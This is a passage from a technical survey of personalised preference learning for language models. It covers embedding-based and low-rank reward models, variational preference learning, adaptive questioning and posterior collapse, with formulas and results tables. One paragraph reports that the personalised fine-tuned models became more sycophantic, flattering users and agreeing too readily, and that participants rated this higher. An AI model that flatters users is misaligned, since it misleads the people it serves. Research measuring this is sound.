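Another version used the soft prompt without any text about the user. It won 39 of the same 76 samples (51%), which is no better than even once ties count for both sides. On a larger set of 70 users and 256 conversation turns, it won 65%. This is better evidence because sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, though the ties and the judge remain a concern. Kirk and colleagues found GPT-4o a poor guide to individual tastes when they checked it against the participants themselves.

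### Asking the users themselves

PRISM-X tested personalised DPO on the people whose choices had trained it. Kirk and colleagues, who include one of P-RLHF's authors, trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, using ten components, ten soft tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$. The 530 returning participants compared it blind with three other models: the original Llama model, one trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, and a Llama model given a written description of the user.

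After the first response, participants preferred the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, ordinary DPO in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0% and the model with a written description in 17.7%. The personalised model won about 53% of the trials in which participants chose one of the two fine-tuned models. This is well below the 62–66% it received from GPT-4o in the earlier test, though the set-ups differ.

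After a full conversation, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the model trained with ordinary DPO 4.3 points higher. About three quarters of the personalised model's improvement came from training on PRISM, and about a quarter from the individual embeddings. The two trained models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

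Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap is small partly because a prompt already reveals something about the person who wrote it, so a pooled model can learn which style suits which kind of question without identifying the user. The limited data for each person may also contribute, and the choices used for training were two years old.

Length explains part of the preference for fine-tuned models. The odds of the first response being chosen rose by a factor of 1.57 for each additional 100 characters it contained. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original, while the advantage of ordinary DPO shrank more. Written descriptions did poorly largely because the model that used them gave shorter responses, and stronger language models would probably make better use of such text.

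Both fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic than the others, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and they more often acted like a friend. Participants rated responses with these traits higher. An embedding learned from ratings can capture a person's susceptibility to flattery as easily as their preference for detail, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

### Later embedding methods for reward models

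Dong and colleagues independently tested the reward-model version and found it the most accurate of eight methods on average. But it only partly learned the preferences of the one minority user in Personal-LLM, and a separate reward model trained only on that user's choices did better. Users share most of the network, and most of its training data comes from users who disagree with the minority user.

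Another weakness of P-RLHF is that it learns each user's offset separately, so nothing directly connects the offsets of users who make similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution from recommendation systems, which predict what someone will like from the tastes of similar people. It builds a graph that links each user to the responses they chose and, by a second kind of link, to those they rejected. Users and responses both have embeddings. At each step, a network updates each user's embedding from the responses linked to it, and each response's embedding from the users linked to it. After a few steps, information has travelled between users who never judged the same response. If Anna and Carla both judged one response, and Carla and Ben both judged another, Anna's choices can affect Ben's embedding.

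Training adjusts the embeddings so that the product of a user's embedding and a response's embedding is higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones. A reward model then applies one adapter for all users and uses each user's trained embedding to select a second from a set of specialised adapters. Users with similar preferences therefore tend to share a specialised adapter, and conflicting preferences need not push the same weights in opposite directions.

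Choi and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier personalised reward models, including ones based on P-RLHF's embeddings. They used a version of UltraFeedback-P with 10,000 simulated users, who made about eight comparisons each when there were two preference rules and 16 when there were four. This setup is close to ideal for the method because, with two rules, about 5,000 users share exactly the same preferences, so pooling their choices makes up for how few each user made.

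The graph also needs overlap between users, so the method needs many people to judge the same responses. About 80,000 choices over 25,993 response pairs means that roughly three users judged each pair. In PRISM, where everyone wrote their own prompts, the graph would split into separate pieces, one for each user, and no information could pass between them.

Other recent reward models compute an embedding from text instead of looking one up. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model summarised each user's history as a short persona, and a second model turned that summary into an embedding for the reward model. *P-GenRM* (2026) embeds users' preference profiles and groups them by similarity. The centre of each group becomes a prototype, a typical set of preferences, which training then refines. The prototypes serve a similar purpose to the shared components in P-RLHF's cluster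 version, but they start from the profiles, whereas P-RLHF's components start from arbitrary values and are learned only from users' choices. Starting from profiles should help when users have made few choices, but people with similar profiles may still choose differently.

The term "embedding-based" has broadened to include reward models that encode a user's past feedback. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it this way, and its examples include Poddar and colleagues' latent-variable method. Unlike a table of user embeddings, such a model can produce an embedding for a user who wasn't in the training data, as long as that user has given some feedback.

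Researchers have also reduced what the model stores for each user. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) keeps one soft prompt of $m$ tokens for everybody and gives each user $m$ numbers, which multiply the tokens:

$$e_{u,j} = z_{u,j}\, p_j \quad \text{for each position } j.$$

Here $p_j$ is the shared token in position $j$, $z_{u,j}$ is the user's number for it, and $e_{u,j}$ is the token the model receives.

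With ten tokens, this takes ten numbers per user, as in P-RLHF's cluster version with ten components. The shared part is a tenth of the size, because it contains one soft prompt instead of ten. The formula is a special case of the cluster version in which each component fills a single token position and leaves the others at zero. It is less flexible, because a user's numbers can strengthen, weaken or reverse each shared token but cannot replace it with a different one.

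## Describing each user by weights on shared reward functions

The cluster version of P-RLHF mixes a few shared soft prompts before the language model processes them. A simpler design mixes the rewards instead. The reward model gives each response K scores rather than one, and each user has K weights that combine them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

All users share the reward functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight of function $k$ for user $u$. Training fits the functions and weights to everyone's comparisons, with $r_u$ in place of the single reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. No one has to specify what the functions measure.

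Suppose there are two shared reward functions. Response A scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.9.

| User's weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 60% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 40% |

The first and last users lean in opposite directions although the responses' scores are the same for both.

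Researchers call this assumption low-rank. It means that a table of rewards, with a row for each user and a column for each response, can be reconstructed from two much smaller tables, one with K weights for each user and the other with K scores for each response. Recommendation systems have long filled in missing ratings this way. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models, where there are far too many possible responses to store a column for each, so a network computes the K scores from the text.

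### Fitting the weights of a new user

For an unseen user, the shared functions stay fixed and only the K weights need fitting. Let $d_j$ be the list of K score differences, chosen minus rejected, in the user's comparison $j$. The loss is

$$-\sum_j \log \sigma(w \cdot d_j).$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with K inputs. The loss is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Learning the functions and the weights together has no such guarantee, because the loss then depends on their product.

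The fit can still be misleading when a user has made very few choices. If a new user has only chosen B over A, then $d = (-0.7, 0.7)$, and the loss keeps falling as the second weight grows relative to the first. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* stops the weights from growing indefinitely by penalising their squares. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but this single choice would then put all the weight on the second function. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and giving no measure of uncertainty.

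### The main versions

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ideal-point model from psychology. Each response is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point, and the user tends to choose the response closer to it. For example, someone whose ideal answer has 200 words would prefer an answer of 180 words to one of 400 or 50. PAL describes each user's ideal point as a weighted average of K prototype points that all users share.

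Ideal points may seem to need a different formula, but they fit the weighted sum. For an answer of length $\ell$ and an ideal length $a$, the reward is

$$-(\ell - a)^2 = -\ell^2 + 2a\ell - a^2.$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in a comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of two shared functions, $-\ell^2$ and $\ell$, with weights 1 and $2a$. A weighted sum can therefore represent a preference for a medium amount if the shared functions include a suitable curve.

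A second version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a long answer to a technical question and a short one to a greeting. It scores responses by an inner product instead of a distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proposed essentially the same weighted sum at about the same time as LoRe and reward factorisation. The methods differ mainly in which weights they allow and how they learn the shared reward functions.

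| Method | What users share | Allowed weights |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Prototype ideal points, fixed or dependent on the prompt | Non-negative, summing to one |
| LoRe | A matrix applied to the output of a frozen reward model | Non-negative, summing to one |
| Reward factorisation | A language model with K outputs | Any real numbers, with a penalty on large ones |
| Reward features | A language model with K outputs | Any real numbers |

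LoRe takes the least compute to train. In its experiments, an existing reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe trains only a K by 4,096 matrix and the users' weights. With ten shared functions (K = 10) and 643 users, that is 47,390 trainable parameters. LoRe also averages the loss within each user first, so users with many comparisons do not dominate the shared functions.

Training in reward factorisation can be unstable, because different random starting values can lead to very different results. The method therefore begins with a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation between users. This step requires many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap, so the study added language-model judgments until each prompt had 50 judgments.

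All four methods personalise the reward model, but Bose and colleagues also derive a version that works directly on policies. This version trains K policies, treats each policy's DPO log-ratio as a shared reward function, and learns each user's weights on those functions.

### What non-negative weights rule out

When weights are non-negative and sum to one, a user's reward gap between two responses lies between the smallest and largest gaps of the shared functions. If every shared function favours A, the model predicts that every user favours A. The model can give a function zero weight for a user who dislikes what it rewards, but this only represents the user as indifferent to it. The restriction also limits how strong a predicted preference can be. In the example above, the largest possible gap is 0.7, so the predicted probability of choosing A is at most 67%, even for a user who always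 chooses it.

Training can work around these limits by learning larger scores and opposing functions, such as one that rewards formality and another that rewards informality. In principle, one extra function equal to minus the sum of the others is enough, so each function doesn't need its own opposite. For example, with the functions $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $-\phi_1 - \phi_2$, weights of 1/2 on each of the last two give $-\phi_1/2$, which describes a user who dislikes the first quality and is indifferent to the second.

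But a model learns an opposing function only if some training users need it. Suppose the training users all like formality to different degrees, and a new user dislikes it. Reward factorisation and reward features can give that user a negative weight, but LoRe cannot, so it would have to learn a new function.

Requiring non-negative weights does reduce the number of ways to describe the same preferences. The two functions in the example could be replaced with their sum and their difference, so that A scores 1.2 and 0.8, and B scores 1.2 and −0.6. Weights of (0.5, 0.3) for the first user and (0.5, −0.3) for the last then reproduce all their earlier rewards. The first new function looks like general quality, on which the responses tie, and the second looks like a matter of taste, on which the users disagree. But no comparison could show whether this description or the original is right. *Language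 Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* notes that any invertible matrix gives another equivalent description. Non-negative weights rule out the one based on the sum and difference, but they usually leave others.

### Results for LoRe

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single shared reward fitted to the same 4,096 numbers. These are the accuracies for unseen users:

| Data | Choices from each new user | Shared reward | LoRe |
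|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Personal-LLM, least diverse users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each Personal-LLM user scores responses by a weighted sum of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. LoRe assumes exactly this structure, so these users suit it unusually well.

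The TL;DR results come from 40 human annotators, half of them held out. LoRe's advantage shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points when each training user supplied 50 more comparisons, mostly because the shared reward improved. Both models also scored far below the 81–87% that Dong and colleagues found a majority vote could reach for the five most active annotators. Much of the initial gap may therefore have come from training the shared reward on too little data, rather than from differences in taste.

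The ten-point gain on PRISM is striking because four choices reveal little about a person. PAL did almost as well as LoRe for users in the training data but fell to 59% for new users. Part of the gain may again be due to the weakness of the shared reward, since its 4,096 weights were learned from about 2,500 comparisons.

### Results with volunteers and simulated users

The study of reward factorisation tested its method on 28 volunteers. The shared reward functions came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise or informal answers. Each volunteer made 30 choices. The first 15 determined their weights. In the last 15, they chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalised version, without knowing that the test had begun.

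Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. This shows that functions learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones. But the study did not include responses adapted with average weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that most volunteers would have liked.

Barreto and colleagues used a harder simulation. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated users who either like or dislike each property, giving 8,192 possible users. With ten choices from each of 500 unseen users, their model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance, though both models date from 2024.

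Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user also brought no improvement. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a model trained without user identifiers does not learn features that capture disagreement. Ten choices may also be too few to fit a whole layer. LoRe also starts from an ordinary reward model, but it uses the training users' identities to reduce 4,096 numbers to a few functions before fitting weights for a new user.

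Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss across the whole population. For $m$ people with $n$ comparisons each, the main term grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average loss varies between people. Adding comparisons per person reduces only the contribution from $V_{\text{within}}$, while adding people reduces both contributions. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 people with ten comparisons each give a term about a third as large as 100 people with 100 each.

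Each person needs to make several choices so that the model can learn which preferences go together. An identifier that appears only once adds nothing to an anonymous comparison, so collecting one comparison from each of as many people as possible would not work for learning the shared functions, even though the bound, taken literally, favours it.

### When users' differences reveal the shared functions

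A learner also needs users whose weights differ enough to tell the reward functions apart. If every training user had the weights (0.8, 0.2), their choices would reveal only the combination $0.8\phi_1 + 0.2\phi_2$. Adding one unit to the first function's score and subtracting four from the second's would not change any of these users' rewards, since $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$. The same change would lower the reward of a user with weights (0.2, 0.8) by 3, so that user's choices could reveal it.

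*Personalized Alignment Revisited* bases a theorem on this idea. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users. In each round, a learner receives a prompt from one of them, offers responses, observes the user's choice and refits its model. The learner's regret is the total reward that users lose over all rounds because its top-ranked response is not their best one.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

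- Every user's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions, the learner's class of models contains the true one, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses.
- The models in the class have bounded parameters, and small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the rewards.
- For every user and prompt, one response beats all the others by at least a fixed margin.

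Some alternative shared functions would lead to worse recommendations even with nearly the same user weights. The user-diversity condition requires the users' weights to be varied enough that every such alternative noticeably changes at least one user's rewards. Weights that span all K directions guarantee this, which takes at least K users.

To see why spanning is enough, let $g$ be the K differences between the true and alternative functions' scores for some response. User $u$'s reward changes by $w_u \cdot g$, and the average squared change across users is

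$$\mathbb{E}_u[(w_u \cdot g)^2] = g^\top G g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u[w_u w_u^\top].$$

If the weights span every direction, this is positive whenever $g$ is not zero. A wrong set of functions then predicts the wrong choice probabilities for at least one user, so enough data will rule it out.

The theorem states that when the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, even if the learner just favours the responses its current model scores highest. When the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. The theorem guarantees only correct recommendations, so the learner does not need to recover one unique set of functions.

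However, the fixed margin may make the diversity condition redundant. If two models give every user nearly the same rewards, and each has a clear best response for every prompt, they will recommend the same responses. An alternative model that users' choices barely distinguish from the true one therefore cannot change the recommendations for these users. This suggests that the other assumptions already imply the condition, in which case the logarithmic bound would never apply. The companion theorem for data collected in advance does not list diversity among its assumptions.

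The main simulation has ten users and ten shared functions. Most of the regret occurs early, and the total levels off well before 200,000 rounds. These users satisfy the diversity condition, so the simulation does not test what happens without it.

Diversity among training users matters more clearly for unseen users, whom the theorem does not cover. A model trained only on people with weights (0.8, 0.2) could be right for all of them and still badly wrong for someone with weights (0.2, 0.8). Developers should therefore recruit many people with different preferences.

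### Making the shared functions readable

Under this formula, a shared function need not measure anything a person would recognise. In the study of reward factorisation, GPT-4 labelled each function after training, based on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" that resembled the traits of the simulated users. In another experiment from the study, which used the extended PRISM data and 40 choices per user, adding functions beyond the sixth brought little improvement, so a developer may have only a few functions to label.

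Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tried to make the functions readable during training. Their mixture-of-experts reward model uses several scoring layers, called experts, as the shared functions. A small network called the router sets the experts' weights from the prompt rather than from a user identifier, so personalising the model means retraining the router on a person's choices.

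Wang and colleagues added three terms to the loss. The first concentrates the weights for each prompt on a few experts. The second spreads the weights across all the experts over many prompts. The third penalises experts whose reward gaps are correlated, to keep them from all learning the same preference. The team tested the resulting model on Reddit questions in four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without giving it the category labels.

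| Measure | Ordinary experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an expert's 50 top prompts that belong to its assigned category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Correlation between experts' reward gaps | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Expert's accuracy in its category, compared with the average expert | −0.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 70.2% |

The sparse experts are much easier to tell apart, but accuracy is nearly three points lower. On a larger and more varied dataset, it was about one point lower. For that dataset, a language model wrote a description of each expert, and the descriptions correlated with the router weights at 0.38, compared with 0.29 for ordinary experts. Human annotators also found the patterns in the sparse experts' prompts more coherent.

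These descriptions mostly concern topics and tasks, such as competition mathematics for one expert and requests for summaries for another. They show where an expert is used but not which responses it scores highly, so we can learn little from them about a user's taste. A user could not choose between "more detail" and "less detail" from a list of these experts.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that separate experts are easier to recombine. They retrained the router on 50 comparisons for each of seven criteria, such as humour and factual accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with sparse experts, and by 9.6 points to 53.5% with ordinary ones. Both models started below 50% because several of the criteria favour responses that an ordinary reward model ranks lower. On Personal-LLM, where comparisons come from simulated individuals rather than named criteria, sparse experts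 gained only 2.5 points, though ordinary experts lost accuracy.

### Discovered functions and named dimensions

The alternative to learning the preference dimensions from data is to choose them in advance, for example helpfulness and brevity, and train a reward function for each. Ryan and colleagues likewise separate methods that need predefined dimensions from those, such as PAL, that do not. Methods that merge model weights instead of summing rewards usually need predefined dimensions.

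Named dimensions are easier to explain and control. A user can ask for more brevity without making comparisons, and a developer can check whether the brevity function rewards brevity. But someone has to choose the dimensions and obtain data for each one. Chen and colleagues object that this lets the designer decide which differences between people count, and that human preferences are more complex than any such list. A user who cares about something missing from the list cannot express it through any combination of weights.

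Discovered functions can capture differences that nobody thought to name and users may be unable to put into words. Learning them requires identifiable users, several choices from each, and enough variety among users. Without further constraints, the functions' meaning can change when a developer retrains the model, because many sets of functions fit the same choices.

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made reward functions for agreed measures, such as safety and factuality, to the learned ones. The hand-made functions would probably need the same fixed weights for every user, because a method that allows negative weights could otherwise learn from a few choices that a user prefers unsafe or false answers.

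## Inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

A new user who picks one brief answer may always want brevity, or may have liked that answer for other reasons. Fitting weights to the choice gives a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. With Bayes' rule, each explanation has a probability that is updated after every choice.

### Updating beliefs about one user

In the earlier population, seven users in ten prefer detail and three prefer brevity. Suppose each now picks their preferred style only 80% of the time. A new user has a 0.30 probability of preferring brevity, or odds of 0.3 to 0.7. A person who prefers brevity picks the brief answer 80% of the time, and a person who prefers detail picks it 20% of the time, so one brief choice multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and raises the probability to 0.63. A second brief choice raises it to 0.87 and a third to 0.96. A detailed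 choice divides the odds by four, so one choice of each kind returns the probability to 0.30.

The predicted chance that the user will pick the brief answer next also rises, from 38% at the start to 58% after one brief choice and 78% after three. The last figure is close to the 80% we would predict if we knew they preferred brevity.

This calculation requires a list of user types, the frequency of each type and how likely each type is to make a given choice. Preference data include none of these. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the list of types with a latent variable and learns the rest from comparisons grouped by user. VPL personalises the reward model, but a developer can also train a policy that takes the same latent variable as input.

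### The variational objective

The latent variable $z$ is a list of numbers, between 8 and 1,024 of them in the experiments. The reward model takes it as a second input, so $r(s, z)$ is the reward of $s$ for a user whose preferences $z$ describes. For a language model, $s$ is a prompt together with a response. In the robot tasks it is the state of the robot and its surroundings. With $z$ fixed, the Bradley–Terry model applies as before:

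$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid z) = \sigma(r(A, z) - r(B, z)).$$

Nobody knows a user's $z$, so the probability of their choices is an average over every value it could have. Write $D$ for the user's comparisons and $p(z)$ for the prior, the distribution of $z$ before the user has chosen anything, which is usually a standard normal distribution. Then

$$p(D) = \int p(z) \prod_j \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_j, z) - r(\text{rejected}_j, z)\big)\, dz.$$

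This integral was a sum of two terms in the example with two types, but it has no closed-form solution when $z$ contains hundreds of numbers and $r$ is a neural network. Averaging over random draws from the prior would not work, because very few draws would fit any particular user's choices.

VPL therefore trains a second network, the encoder. It takes the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid D)$, given by a mean and a spread for each number in $z$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over $z$ drawn from the encoder. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

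$$\log p(D) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\sum_j \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_j, z) - r(\text{rejected}_j, z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Training raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the quantity we want. The first term is high when values of $z$ from the encoder predict the user's choices well. The second penalises the encoder's distribution $q$ for differing from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule, so for a given reward model the bound is highest when $q$ equals that posterior.

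The example with two types shows how the terms trade off. These are the values after one brief choice, for three possible outputs of the encoder:

| Probability of preferring brevity | Fit | Penalty | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, the prior | −1.194 | 0 | −1.194 |
| 0.63, from Bayes' rule | −0.734 | 0.234 | −0.968 |
| 1.00 | −0.223 | 1.204 | −1.427 |

A certain estimate fits the single choice best, but it is the worst of the three after the penalty. The middle row equals $\ln 0.38$, the exact log-probability of choosing the brief answer.

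In practice, Poddar and colleagues multiply the penalty by a weight. In the control tasks, the weight rises and falls between 0 and 1 during training. For language models, it is 0.0001 on Pets, their simulated dataset about animals, and zero on UltraFeedback-P. With a weight of zero, the objective is no longer the lower bound, and the last row of the table would score best. The loss then does not favour a spread-out estimate, so the spread of $z$ need not reflect how uncertain the model should be about the user.

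### The version for language models

VPL compresses a user's earlier comparisons, because feeding eight of them to a language model as text would add sixteen responses to every input. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, the list of numbers it computes at the last token. These embeddings stay fixed, so the developer computes them only once.

For each comparison, a small network takes the embeddings of the two responses and the user's choice, and outputs a summary. An attention layer then combines the summaries, weighting some more than others, to produce the distribution of $z$. Attention works on any number of items, so the number of choices can vary, for example from two to eight.

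To score a new response, VPL draws a value of $z$, joins it to the response's embedding and passes the result through another small network. Because that network processes the two together, $z$ can change which of two responses scores higher. Training also fits a LoRA adapter to the language model.

Each comparison appears four or eight times in training, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential on larger datasets with more users. It presumably stops the model from tying a prediction to one sample of the user's other choices.

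### Accuracy on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with an ordinary reward model and with distributional preference learning, the earlier method that outputs a spread of scores without identifying the user. These are the accuracies:

| Data | Language model | Ordinary | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, contested pairs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
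| UltraFeedback-P, two user types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four user types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two user types | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

The GPT-2 figures average three training runs, and the Llama figures come from one.

The 25-point gain with two types reflects how UltraFeedback-P was filtered. Poddar and colleagues kept about 4,000 of the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, all pairs on which the two types disagree, so the ordinary model can do no better than chance. The result shows that the encoder can tell the two types apart, but it is weak evidence of how much personalisation would help on typical comparisons. If the method gained 25 points on this 6% of pairs and nothing elsewhere, accuracy over the whole dataset would rise by less than two points.

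The users' earlier choices also come from a small fixed survey, with 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. The encoder can memorise what each answer reveals about the user, and it may do worse on unfamiliar questions. When there are two types of user who always disagree, a single answer is in principle enough to identify a user's type. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that VPL relies on a survey and would like it to use preferences people express during a conversation.

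Four types are harder to tell apart, partly because two of them may give the same answer to a survey question. Another experiment used data only from the user type that values honesty, to check that VPL does no harm when everyone agrees. An ordinary reward model was right 77.0% of the time, and VPL 77.2%. If 77% is typical of what a model could reach for a known type, then with four types VPL closed only about a third of the gap between 53.5% and that figure. This is a rough estimate, because the other three types may be easier or harder to predict.

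In the test with flipped answers described earlier, VPL was more accurate when it had more answers from each user, as expected from Bayes' rule. For example, suppose there are two equally common types of user who disagree on every question, and each answer has a 75% chance of matching the user's type. Two answers then identify the type 75% of the time, and eight identify it 93% of the time. When half the answers were flipped, they carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model.

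### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues train one policy on the rewards for all users, but these rewards may not be comparable between users, a problem that accuracy does not reveal. The Bradley–Terry model constrains only the gap between two rewards, so the same preferences can have rewards of 100 and 50 for one user and 50 and 0 for another. The size of the gap is also poorly determined for someone who always makes the same choice, because a gap of 5 already predicts that choice with 99.3% probability and a gap of 50 fits slightly better.

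A policy that serves many users then learns mostly from those with the largest rewards. The size of the rewards also matters for language models, because the best policy under the usual penalty depends on the reward divided by $\beta$. Multiplying a user's rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so that user would get much more extreme responses than someone with the same tastes and smaller rewards.

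The repair is to replace each reward with a win probability, the average chance that this user would prefer $s$ to other examples $s'$ from the data:

$$\tilde r(s, z) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\sigma(r(s, z) - r(s', z))\big].$$

Suppose one user's rewards for three responses are 0, 5 and 10, and another's are 0, 50 and 100. If we average each response's probability of being preferred to each of the three, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5, both users get about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. These averages always lie between 0 and 1, and they keep each user's ranking because a higher reward raises every probability in the average. The spacing can change, however, because it depends on which examples are in the comparison set.

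In a maze task, policies trained on win probabilities reached the user's goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards or on two simpler rescalings. Dividing each reward by the user's average reward was especially harmful.

### One policy for all users

The policy takes $z$ as an input alongside the current state. Poddar and colleagues start with recorded robot movements without rewards. For each recording, they draw a $z$ from the prior and use the reward model to score every step as a user with that $z$ would. They then train the policy on the scored recordings using offline reinforcement learning, which doesn't try new actions during training. For a new user, the encoder estimates $z$ from their choices, and the policy uses that estimate without further training.

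The policy trains on values of $z$ from the prior but later receives values from the encoder. The penalty in the variational objective keeps the two distributions similar. With a penalty weight of zero, as on UltraFeedback-P, the encoder could produce values unlike any the policy was trained on, so a developer would need to train the policy on the encoder's outputs.

All the personalised policies in the study ran in simulation. In the maze, different users wanted the agent to reach different locations. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences and sent the agent to a place nobody wanted, whereas VPL did nearly as well as a policy that knew the true goal. In another task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, and VPL again adapted to the user while the ordinary model did not.

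Two further tasks took place in a simulated home. In one, a robot put a bowl in one of five locations. In the other, it tidied kitchen objects, sorting them by material for some users and by function for others. Each task needed a single decision, so the robot picked the option with the highest reward. The ordinary model followed the majority, who wanted the bowl on the desk, while VPL adapted to each of the five users. VPL also beat the other methods when tested with 100 users whose rankings of the locations varied.

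These tasks show that one policy can behave differently for different values of $z$. Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model on language, so their results don't show whether a language model trained this way would write responses that suit the user.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal much more than others. Information gain measures this as the expected reduction in uncertainty about $z$, in bits. In the example with two types, the uncertainty about a new user starts at 0.88 bits. Asking the user to choose between a brief and a detailed response removes 0.24 bits on average. If both types would choose the same response 80% of the time, the user's choice removes no uncertainty.

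VPL samples many sets of two to eight questions and runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set ($2^8 = 256$ combinations for eight questions). It then keeps the set with the highest expected information gain about $z$. The calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, which simplifies it but ignores what the model has learned about the population.

In the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest the approach could also work for language models but did not test this. The search happens only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier answers.

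*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that chooses each question based on the user's previous answers. CAPE asks about named criteria, such as the level of detail, instead of showing pairs of responses. It first learns from complete preference profiles which criteria go together. For example, users who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. CAPE uses each answer to update a latent variable, which changes its predictions for criteria it has not asked about. The next question is the one expected to reveal most about the latent variable. This is not always the question with the most uncertain answer, because a user's taste for analogies might be hard to guess but reveal nothing about their other preferences.

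After five questions, CAPE gives the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response. This personalises the policy through its input, so CAPE needs no personalised reward model. On medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, the responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time. CAPE's own model has only about 12,000 parameters, while an eight-billion-parameter model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning reached 68.5%. Most of CAPE's advantage came from the learned links between criteria. Adapting the questions to the answers saved about one more question per user.

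The users in this test answered without error from a fixed profile. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) builds the same assumption into its method, which rules out any preferences that conflict with an answer. This finds a good response in fewer questions, but one careless choice can rule out the user's real preferences. In the example with two types, Bayes' rule would still give a 37% chance that a user prefers detail after choosing a brief response once.

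### Posterior collapse

Information gain is useful only if the encoder responds to the user's answers. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone, so the latent variable carries no information about the user and the personalised reward model becomes an ordinary one. Researchers already knew of this failure in other latent-variable models, and Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it also affects VPL.

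The reward model can learn to ignore $z$ because it already receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without knowing the user. Early in training, the encoder's output is unreliable, so the reward model improves faster by using the text alone. Once the reward model ignores $z$, a better estimate of $z$ no longer improves the fit, but the penalty still pulls the encoder towards the prior. Kim and Kim observed that the encoder's means and spreads first varied with the user's choices, then settled at the prior's values of zero and one.

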